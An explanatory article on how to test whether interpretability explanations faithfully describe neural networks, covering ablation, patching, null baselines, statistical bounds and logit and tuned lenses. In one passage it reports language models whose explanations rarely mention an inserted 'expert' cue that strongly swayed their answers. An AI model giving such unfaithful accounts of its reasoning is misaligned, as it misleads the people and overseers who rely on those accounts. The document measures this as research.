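# Standards of evidence for claiming that an explanation is faithful to a neural network

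## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Neural networks learn from data, and nobody writes down the steps a trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Interpretability research tries to explain those steps in simpler terms. An explanation can be an algorithm, a map of the network's working parts, a decoder that extracts information from its internal numbers, or a description in words. It is faithful if it accurately represents the computation the network performs. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, but a plausible explanation may not be faithful, and plausibility is much easier to achieve.

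*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a very small network that can be explained in two ways. Two internal values, A and B, both copy an input X (0 or 1), and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X when the network runs normally. One explanation is that X affects Y only through A, while B has no effect. The other is that Y is 1 whenever either A or B is. Both explanations give the correct output for every input. Their predictions differ only when someone changes an internal value directly.

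| Run | Network's Y | "Through A alone" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, researcher sets A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, researcher sets B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The single-path explanation is shorter and sounds sensible, and it is wrong about how the network works.

Trained networks pose the same problem. Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), studied networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found two different algorithms for the one task. Both place each number a on a circle at (cos ka, sin ka), for a handful of frequencies k. The "clock" algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to get the angle of their sum. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points, which lands somewhere inside the circle, and then doubles the angle of the result, for which it needs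 only an absolute value and no multiplication. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the score that the pizza algorithm assigns to a candidate answer c at one frequency:

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The clock's score lacks the factor in front. That factor does not depend on c, so both algorithms favour the same answer. Recording only the answers therefore cannot distinguish them, but recording the scores can, because the pizza's scores shrink for some pairs a and b and the clock's do not. Whether the two algorithms give the same outputs depends on whether "output" means the answer or the scores.

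### The parts of a transformer, and two ways to interfere with them

Most current work on faithfulness concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Its activations at a point inside the network are the numbers it computes there for a given input.

Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

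h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers can split the computation into contributions from separate components because the components' outputs are added together. The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over token positions and uses them to move information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position on its own. A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that somebody proposes as the source of a behaviour.

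A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations. Researchers often project an activation onto a direction and take the resulting number as the strength of one feature, such as how much a passage has to do with the colour blue. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds for some features but not others.

Ablation means replacing an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input, to see what changes. Patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, so that the replacement carries specific information. Both use the same measurement. If M is some number read from the output, for instance the score of the correct answer, the effect of a part S on input x is

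effect(S, x) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

Ablation and patching can lead to different conclusions about the same part. In the toy network with X = 1, ablating either A or B to zero leaves the output unchanged, because the other still carries the signal. A researcher who removes parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters. But patching A's value from the X = 1 run into the X = 0 run flips the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation overdetermination, the philosophers' term for an effect that has several causes, each enough by itself. It also happens in language models, where redundant pathways can compensate for a removed component.

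### Where the distinction came from

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stated the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations in the form most later work uses. The terminology is older (they trace "faithful" to 1985), but they found that researchers in natural language processing routinely confused the two properties or didn't say which one they were testing. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing but false explanation may leave the judge worse off than having no explanation at all.

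They concluded from this that tests for faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people can only judge whether an explanation looks right. Showing that people perform better with an explanation doesn't establish that it is faithful either. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their performance would improve, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

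Jacovi and Goldberg also set out the assumptions behind the tests then in use. One, which they listed without defending, was that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The clock and pizza networks are a fairly direct counterexample if "predictions" means answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also asked for faithfulness to be graded by degree instead of judged yes or no. An explanation simplifies, so it must be wrong on some inputs, and anyone who looks hard enough will find a counterexample. It is therefore more useful to know how far an explanation holds and on which inputs.

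The best-known early scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets that reached its conference version in 2020. The explanations here are rationales, the words in an input that supposedly led to the prediction. Write m(x) for the probability the model gives its predicted answer on the full input x, and r for the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

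sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model answers "forest" with probability 0.9. If deleting the rationale lowers the probability to 0.3, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.6, and a higher score is better. If keeping only the rationale gives a probability of 0.8, sufficiency is the drop of 0.1. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score is better.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit these two criteria to Jacovi and Goldberg. But Jacovi and Goldberg themselves attribute them to Yu and colleagues and to DeYoung and colleagues, whose benchmark came out five months before Jacovi and Goldberg's paper. DeYoung and colleagues in turn follow Yu and colleagues (2019).

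In one comparison from the benchmark, the more plausible explanation scored lower on faithfulness. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared words ranked by a model's attention weights with words ranked by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs. Attention agreed better with the evidence human annotators had marked, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But deleting LIME's top-ranked words reduced the model's confidence more. The average drop over several cut-offs, called comprehensiveness, was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking.

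Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree. Suppose a classifier gives a review 0.8 if it contains "great" or "superb" and a further 0.2 if it contains "recommend", and a review contains all three words. The rationale "great" has a sufficiency of 0.2 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because the output stays the same when "great" is removed and "superb" remains. The rationale "recommend" has a sufficiency of 0.8 and a comprehensiveness of 0.2. "Great" is therefore the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, where lower is better, but "recommend" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can arise between these two scores, and between either of them and a third, infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation's importance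 values predict changes in the output. They argue that faithfulness is one relation that people have only partly specified, so disagreement need not mean that any of the scores is broken. Whoever runs a test has to specify the rest, starting with exactly what the explanation claims about the model.

### Four claims of rising strength

For explanations of a network's internals, it helps to separate four things somebody might be claiming.

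1. The explanation predicts the network's outputs. Prediction agreement, the match between the two sets of outputs on the same inputs, tests this.
2. It also names parts that matter. Ablating those parts tests this, as does causal basis alignment, which measures how far the directions that matter to the explanation also matter, and in the same way, to the network.
3. It also gives those parts the right role. The test is to swap internal values between runs and count how often the network then gives the output the explanation predicts, a share known as interchange intervention accuracy.
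4. It also leaves out nothing that matters. Researchers test this by ablating everything outside the explanation, by checking that circuit and network respond alike when any subset of the circuit's parts goes (ablation completeness), or by rebuilding the activations from the explanation and measuring what is missing.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. In the toy network, the statement "Y equals X" predicts every output but names no parts. The explanation "through A alone" names a part that matters, since patching A can flip the output, but it omits B. A third explanation, that Y is 1 only when A *and* B are both 1, names both parts but gets their role wrong. With X = 0 and A patched to 1, it predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

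More than one explanation can fit a network's internals perfectly. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), trained a small network on exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A full explanation of such a network has to give both the algorithm and where in the network each step happens. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings onto the activations, including some for each algorithm. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that an explanation fits than that it is the one correct explanation, and it is evidence of neither without a null baseline, the score the same method gets where there is nothing to find.

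How strong a claim of faithfulness must be depends on what the explanation is for. If a user wants to know how a model will answer a slightly different question, an explanation that predicts the model's outputs may be enough. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) requires more than that if it relies on how the model arrives at its behaviour.

### Current definitions

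Recent papers define faithfulness at different points on this scale. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies the explanations language models give of their own answers, calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. It tests this by showing observers an answer with and without its explanation and comparing how well they predict the model's response to a related question. This definition doesn't involve the model's internal parts, so "Y equals X" would score very well as an explanation of the toy network.

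Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reject the view that agreement on outputs is enough. They call such agreement "behavioural faithfulness" and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, the extent to which the intermediate states an explanation gives for each layer closely match the network's activations at that layer, over some distribution of inputs. This standard is much more demanding, because the explanation has to be right at every step. But the "A and B" explanation gives the correct values of A, B and Y on every normal run, so it meets the formal definition even though it misdescribes how the values combine. Ayonrinde and Jaburi clearly want explanations to describe the mechanism, and they require causal explanations elsewhere in the paper, but their definition of explanatory faithfulness compares activations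 without changing any of them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, defines faithfulness in terms of interventions. Its definition covers attributions, which are explanations that assign importance scores to inputs or internal variables, and it has two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it, so that |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in an output score, Δ̂ is the predicted change and ξ is a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires the network's training to have prepared it for the altered states the intervention creates. Without validity, a researcher who deletes words or zeroes a vector may only be measuring how the network behaves on inputs unlike any in its training. This objection applies to the ERASER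 scores on most models.

On this account, faithfulness is always relative to a list of permitted interventions, and the choice of list can change the result. Showing that the "A and B" explanation is wrong requires making A and B differ, which never happens in normal operation. A strict reading of validity forbids that experiment, so the wrong explanation passes. Madsen and colleagues also give a looser rule for internal variables, under which an edit is valid if it stays within the range of observed values. A takes both 0 and 1 in ordinary runs, so this rule allows the experiment and the explanation fails. The strict reading guards against artefacts but hides redundancy. The looser rule seems more useful for post-hoc work on ordinary networks, provided the researcher reports which states were unusual.

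Madsen and colleagues distinguish between causal and semantic faithfulness, which neither of the other definitions does. Suppose an internal variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The attribution may exactly predict the effect of changing that variable, but the label gives readers an incomplete idea of what changed. Madsen and colleagues' paper therefore also requires that the label describe the variable accurately, and that the labelled variables together account for a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported.

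Researchers also use "faithfulness" in different senses. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list "attribution faithfulness", the match between importance scores and measured effects, as one of five dimensions of evaluation, with completeness and causal validity listed separately. They also observe that researchers often call a circuit faithful when it is both necessary for a behaviour and sufficient to reproduce it. Many circuit papers use "faithfulness" even more narrowly, for the share of a behaviour that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. Calling this share the circuit recovery score distinguishes it from the general property.

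## Fixing the claim, the baselines and the margin of error before testing

A faithfulness score depends on which inputs and interventions the researcher picks and on how much mismatch counts as failure. A researcher who settles these after seeing results can often find a combination that favours the explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found a small example of this in a study of how language models explain their own answers. One intervention had a positive effect on the questions reserved for choosing the experimental settings, with an interval that excluded zero. On fresh questions, the estimate was slightly negative and its interval included zero.

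Undeclared choices also make studies hard to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points to two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

### What to write down

Before computing any score, a researcher should write down the behaviour to explain, the distribution of inputs, the kind of intervention, the tolerance, at least one rival explanation, and the result that would refute the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* expresses part of this list in a formula. If q is a question about the network (such as "what would it output if this activation had that value?"), the error of an explanation e is

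L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures the mismatch between two answers. The researcher has to declare D, how often each question comes up, and which explanations are being compared. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e) when the questions are swaps of internal values and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A researcher can still choose a D or a set of questions that makes a preferred explanation look better, but declaring the choice lets readers notice.

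*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) is a convenient example. Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M, a small open language model, prompts containing long runs of the symbols B and C. Changing the counts of B and C shifted the model's preference between two arbitrary answer words, "various" and "successful". They looked for a set of at most 12 of the model's 384 attention heads that carries this shift. The last two rows below show what their controls imply.

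| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The preference for "various" over "successful" shifts with the symbol counts |
| Input distribution | Prompts with 200 Bs and Cs, of which 50 or 150 are Bs, in one of four orderings |
| Intervention | At the last position, set the chosen heads' outputs to zero; separately, replace them with their average under the other count |
| Tolerance | Zeroing removes at least 85% of the shift; replacement reproduces it with a score of at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect |
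| Rival explanation | Any equally large set of heads from the same layers would do as well |
| Refuting result | Twelve heads miss either threshold, or random sets score as high |

The heads met both thresholds in three of the four orderings, in one of them with a single head. When all the Cs came first, even 12 heads removed just 65.5% of the shift, so the claim fails for that ordering. The rival explanation did badly in every ordering, since random sets of heads removed between 2% and 7% of the shift on average.

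Li and colleagues also asked whether heads found this way matter for ordinary language, which is a separate claim about different inputs and needs its own list. The model read sixteen short reports that an item was, for example, open or not closed, and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. Ablating eight heads chosen using only symbol prompts lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads.

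### The assumptions behind a causal claim

The list fixes what to measure but doesn't explain why the measurement would support a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should also state their identification assumptions, a term from econometrics for the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the data. They name three for patching: the chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, patching must not activate pathways dormant in normal runs, and the output score must capture the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect doesn't establish any of them. In the toy network, for example, patching A flips the output even though B is a second pathway.

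Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers chosen to cover four families of methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. None contained a test that could have refuted its causal claim, though three included a sensitivity analysis. Five papers used a validation score, such as the effect of an ablation, in place of an argument that the proposed mechanism was the cause, and three more partly did.

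In a second audit, two coders examined 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Validation scores replaced causal argument in 19 papers if the coders' disagreements are resolved in the papers' favour, and in 26 if they are not. Lin and Liu warn that these counts depend on the coding rules and do not estimate how common the practice is in the field. The coders' agreement was only 0.43 on whether validation scores replaced causal argument and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

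The coders in the larger audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly show whether a paper has a dedicated section. Lin and Liu nonetheless treat the absence of such sections in all 30 papers as their most robust finding. The ten-paper audit had only one coder, but it is better evidence on this point because that coder searched the main texts.

Lin and Liu propose disclosure as the remedy. They want a paper's abstract to state whether the claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section should then list the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each. For every core assumption, researchers should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it, and discuss how the conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu apply this to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small for indirect object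 identification, the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The researchers who found the circuit would have had to state and test the assumptions that it contains every pathway for the task and that patching activates no parallel ones. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could turn into boilerplate.

### Controlling for the variable in the claim

An experiment can directly test the assumption that an effect comes from the variable in the claim rather than from disturbing the network in general. Eftekharizadeh did this with multiple-choice questions, to which he added a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations of their answers mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. The experiments tested whether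 the computation behind the explanation draws on the cue at all.

Eftekharizadeh's standard pairs every favourable score with a control that uses the same procedure but lacks the identity of the variable:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the model's output by 0.194, but patching in activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect was specific to the cue. Without that baseline, the 0.194 would have looked like evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

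The most instructive failure involved directions fitted to the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. They predicted the cue well, explaining about 95% of the variance on held-out questions. Erasing them shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first word by only 0.28% of the shift caused by changing the cue itself. This effect was still clearly above zero and larger than that of random directions with the same statistical profile as the activations. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels recording which option each cue named and fitted new directions in the same way. These reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The claim failed because, under a rule fixed before anyone opened the test data, the control's share had to be below 50% even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. The comparison with random directions alone would not have revealed the problem.

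None of the three models passed. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one of two interventions, but the edits to the real direction were roughly three and twelve times as large as those to its two controls. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass and the imbalance together and did not change the rule. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, so even a pass with equal-sized edits would not have isolated the effect of the cue's identity. A failure means only "not established", since the model could use the cue by a route the experiment did not test.

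### Null baselines

The scrambled labels are one kind of null baseline. Four kinds are in common use, and each addresses a different worry.

| Null baseline | What it replaces | What a high score on it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The network's learned weights | The method finds structure that training did not create |
| Shuffled labels | The true label of each example | The fitting procedure produces the score by itself |
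| Random components of matched size | The components the explanation names | Any disturbance that large has the effect |
| Control task | The real property, by an arbitrary one that can be memorised | The probe does the learning, not the network |

Control tasks come from work on probes, small classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. A probe with enough capacity can learn almost anything, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and training the same kind of probe on those labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and scores 90% on the control, while a simpler probe gets 93% and 60%. The simpler probe is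 slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 33 points rather than 5, so it gives better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with entirely random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, many of its activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. These correlations would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

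Other false positives are well above chance, and a correction doesn't remove them. The paper's remedy is to run the whole method again on B randomised networks and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so at least 20 are needed to get below 0.05. Three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks, show how much the comparison matters.

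- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. On no layer was the trained network significantly better than the randomised ones.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the randomised networks, and by much less than they beat a simple guess.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in the small model Pythia-160M. The embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer runs, already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers left about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the final layers the difference was clear.

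The activations in the first two experiments contained the information, but much of it was already in the input, and a comparison with random guessing attributes that part to the network too. A random-weight baseline isolates what training added. It is useful for other methods as well as probes, since even swap tests can give high scores on random networks. Researchers can run it with one forward pass or less by randomising a single block of layers or rotating the activations at the layer under study.

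### When several explanations pass

An explanation can beat every null baseline even when other explanations fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could single out one value for it, and explanations of networks often fail this condition. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mapped candidate algorithms onto an exclusive-or network, and also worked in the opposite direction, starting from circuits. It ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that gave all the right answers. The neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

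The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks.

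These networks are tiny and the tasks are toy tasks. The researchers accept that large language models might behave differently, but they want to see that demonstrated. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits.

More varied interventions can rule out some rival explanations. In the toy network, A alone, B alone, and both together each still give the right outputs when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, but setting A and B directly rules out both single-path circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding questions can shrink but never enlarge the set of explanations that answer every question perfectly. The rival explanation listed in advance should therefore be one that the planned interventions could distinguish from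 the main claim. If they can't, researchers should report all the surviving explanations. That may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or steer the network.

### How much a finite test can establish

Suppose a researcher draws 300 swaps at random from the declared distribution, and the explanation predicts the network's output correctly every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

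p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With no failures in 300 tests, the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. When no test fails, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. A single failure in the 300 would have raised it to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to inputs and swaps drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and the tests must be independent. Ten prompts with thirty paraphrases each don't count as 300 independent tests. The bound also allows an explanation to fail every time on a rare kind of input. If that kind makes up a thousandth of the distribution, 300 random tests have a 74% chance of including none of it. This is a serious gap for safety, because someone may deliberately search for those inputs.

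The calculation also assumes that the researcher decided on 300 tests beforehand. In practice, people check results as they come in and stop when they like what they see, or run more tests of the kind that just failed. Either habit invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a method that permits both.

Each test in this method gives a score between 0 and 1, and the quantity of interest is the average score over the declared inputs and interventions. If the number of tests n is fixed, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the observed average is within

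√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 300 tests and δ = 0.05 this margin is 0.078. It is much looser than the 1% above because it covers any score between 0 and 1 and ignores how little the results varied. For pass/fail tests with a fixed n, the exact calculation is the better choice, and Asiaee allows it.

To permit early stopping, Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, *all* contain the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible sample sizes, giving 6δ/(π²n²) to size n. After 300 tests the margin is 0.161, about twice that of the single interval, but the researcher may stop as soon as the margin is small enough.

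A second version recovers most of the loss by treating the test as a series of bets. For each candidate value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against m. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(score − m), where the gambler must choose λ before seeing the score. If m is correct, the game is fair and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so any m against which the gambler reaches $20 can be ruled out. Consistent scores make the money grow quickly. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a digit-recognition network with a version that kept half the units of one hidden layer. The two agreed on about 99% of swaps, and the betting method certified at least 90% agreement after 64 tests, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method.

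Choosing tests adaptively requires weights. If Π is the declared distribution of interventions and the researcher wants to concentrate on some other distribution r, the method draws from the mixture

q = (1 − α)Π + αr

and multiplies each score by Π/q. If a kind of swap makes up 2% of the declared distribution but 20% of the tests, each of its results counts for a tenth. The average then still estimates performance on the declared distribution. With α = 0.3 no weight can exceed 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, so no single test dominates. The researcher has to choose r before seeing the next result.

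In Asiaee's experiments, using this freedom increased the number of tests needed. Certifying a borderline case took a median of 3,800 tests when past failures guided the sampling, against 1,217 with ordinary random sampling. Even showing that an explanation was poor took more tests, with a median of 118 against 88.

The certificate's meaning also depends on the declared distribution. The halved network agreed with the original on 99% of swaps when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when that chance was 50%. Asiaee also points out that the method deals with estimating a score from limited data, not with whether the score identifies the right mechanism.

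### A protocol with five dimensions

Barez and colleagues combine many of these precautions in a general protocol that evaluates an explanation on five dimensions, with several possible measures for each.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match measured effects? | Correlation between a component's score and the effect of ablating it |
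| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening has at least a minimum effect |
| Stability | Do findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between results from different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Necessity: 1 − (performance with them ablated ÷ normal performance) |
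| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

The protocol has five steps:

1. Define the model, the layers, the behaviour and the criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions or individual neurons.
3. Apply the method with several random seeds and settings.
4. Evaluate the results on all five dimensions.
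5. Report all five, including failures and behaviour left unexplained.

For tests of necessity and sufficiency, Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to compare the components they are testing with random components of matched size. None of the five steps requires researchers to specify a rival explanation or a result that would refute the claim, so a researcher who follows the protocol should add both. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement applies to the last dimension.

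Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis and will need calibration from experience. The same is true of Li and colleagues' 85% and Eftekharizadeh's 50% thresholds. Fixing an arbitrary threshold in advance still prevents anyone from changing it to suit the result, and publishing the underlying scores lets readers apply a stricter threshold if they prefer.

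## Does the explanation predict the network's outputs?

Researchers measure prediction agreement by running the explanation and the network on the same sample of inputs, comparing each pair of outputs and averaging the results. The test is easy to run because it doesn't require changing anything inside the network. An explanation that fails the test is wrong about the network's behaviour on the inputs where it fails, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is faithful.

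The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, which ignores confidence. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the explanation gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both favour "yes", so they agree fully. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves. If P is the network's distribution and Q is the explanation's,

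KL(P‖Q) = sum over answers of P · log₂(P/Q)

In the example, this is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. Identical distributions score 0. Swapping P and Q gives 0.45 bits, so researchers need to report which order they used.

For a series of numbers, such as a neuron's activation on each word of a text, the usual measure is correlation, which ignores scale. If the real activations on four words are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the explanation predicts 0, 0, 4 and 1, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the nonzero predictions are half the real values.

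### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A language model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix, the unembedding W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, tried the same step on the earlier layers of GPT-2. This is the logit lens:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) · W_U

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling. The formula treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. The decoded guesses were often sensible and gradually converged on the model's final prediction. For example, after "model with 175", an earlier layer's top guess was "million", and the final prediction was a comma.

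nostalgebraist's post measured convergence using KL divergence from the final output, which seemed to show the input vanishing in one jump after the first layer. Readers suggested also measuring divergence from the input, and the jump was then far smaller. nostalgebraist added a note calling the original picture misleading, since KL divergence isn't a distance.

Nobody trains the logit lens to agree with the network's output, so any agreement is at least a finding about the network. But the lens is unreliable. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token. They also measured the lens's bias, the KL divergence between the model's average prediction over many texts and the lens's average prediction. The bias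 was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, first translates each layer's activations into the form that the unembedding expects:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ and the constant vector b_ℓ are learned separately for each layer, by minimising

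average over inputs of KL(final output ‖ TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ))

The tuned lens had much less bias. Across models with up to 20 billion parameters, it also had lower perplexity, which measures how poorly a predictor predicts the actual next token. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

### Why a decoder trained to agree proves little

Training rewards the tuned lens for matching the model's output, however it does so. Suppose somebody asks a model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and a middle layer represents "Tchaikovsky" but not yet "Russian". Activations that represent Tchaikovsky often come before the output "Russian", so the lens can learn to translate one into the other. It will then show "Russian" at a layer that doesn't yet represent it, which predicts the output correctly but misdescribes the layer.

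Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this pattern in Anthropic's Claude models, using six kinds of prompt for which they knew an unspoken intermediate step. The tuned lens matched the final output better than any other lens at every depth, but it recovered fewer of the intermediate steps than the plain logit lens, and almost none for two kinds of prompt. Their own Jacobian lens, which they derive from an activation's average effect on later outputs, recovered the most intermediate steps but agreed with the output least through most of the network. Testing their own method might have biased the comparison in its favor, but that doesn't explain why the logit lens recovered more steps than the tuned lens.

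In roughly the first third of the layers, they found that the tuned lens's matrix A_ℓ had almost no effect. The tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, so the improvement is not evidence of how the layer processes a particular prompt.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that very common tokens dominate the tuned lens's top guesses in early layers. This may mean that models start their predictions from common words and refine them, or that the lens defaults to common words when it can decode little else. The paper therefore treats the lens's bias as a rival explanation to test. The logit lens decodes early layers too poorly to settle the question.

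A predictor that ignores its input can even score best in a comparison. The LessWrong post *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that a lens came out ahead on one score while producing only nine different top guesses across 60 prompts. Its top five guesses were all filler, such as commas and spaces. The best constant prediction, such as the average output, is therefore a sensible null baseline for any decoder, and researchers should report how much the decoder improves on it.

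A trained lens is more informative where it disagrees with the output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from an artificial random process whose correct next-token probabilities the researchers could calculate. At early-to-middle layers, the tuned lens came closer to those probabilities than the model's final output. The lens had been trained only to copy that output, so it had no obvious way to learn the better prediction from it. More likely, the layer already contained a near-optimal prediction and later layers moved away from it. This is fairly good evidence that the layer contained the information, but not that the model used it.

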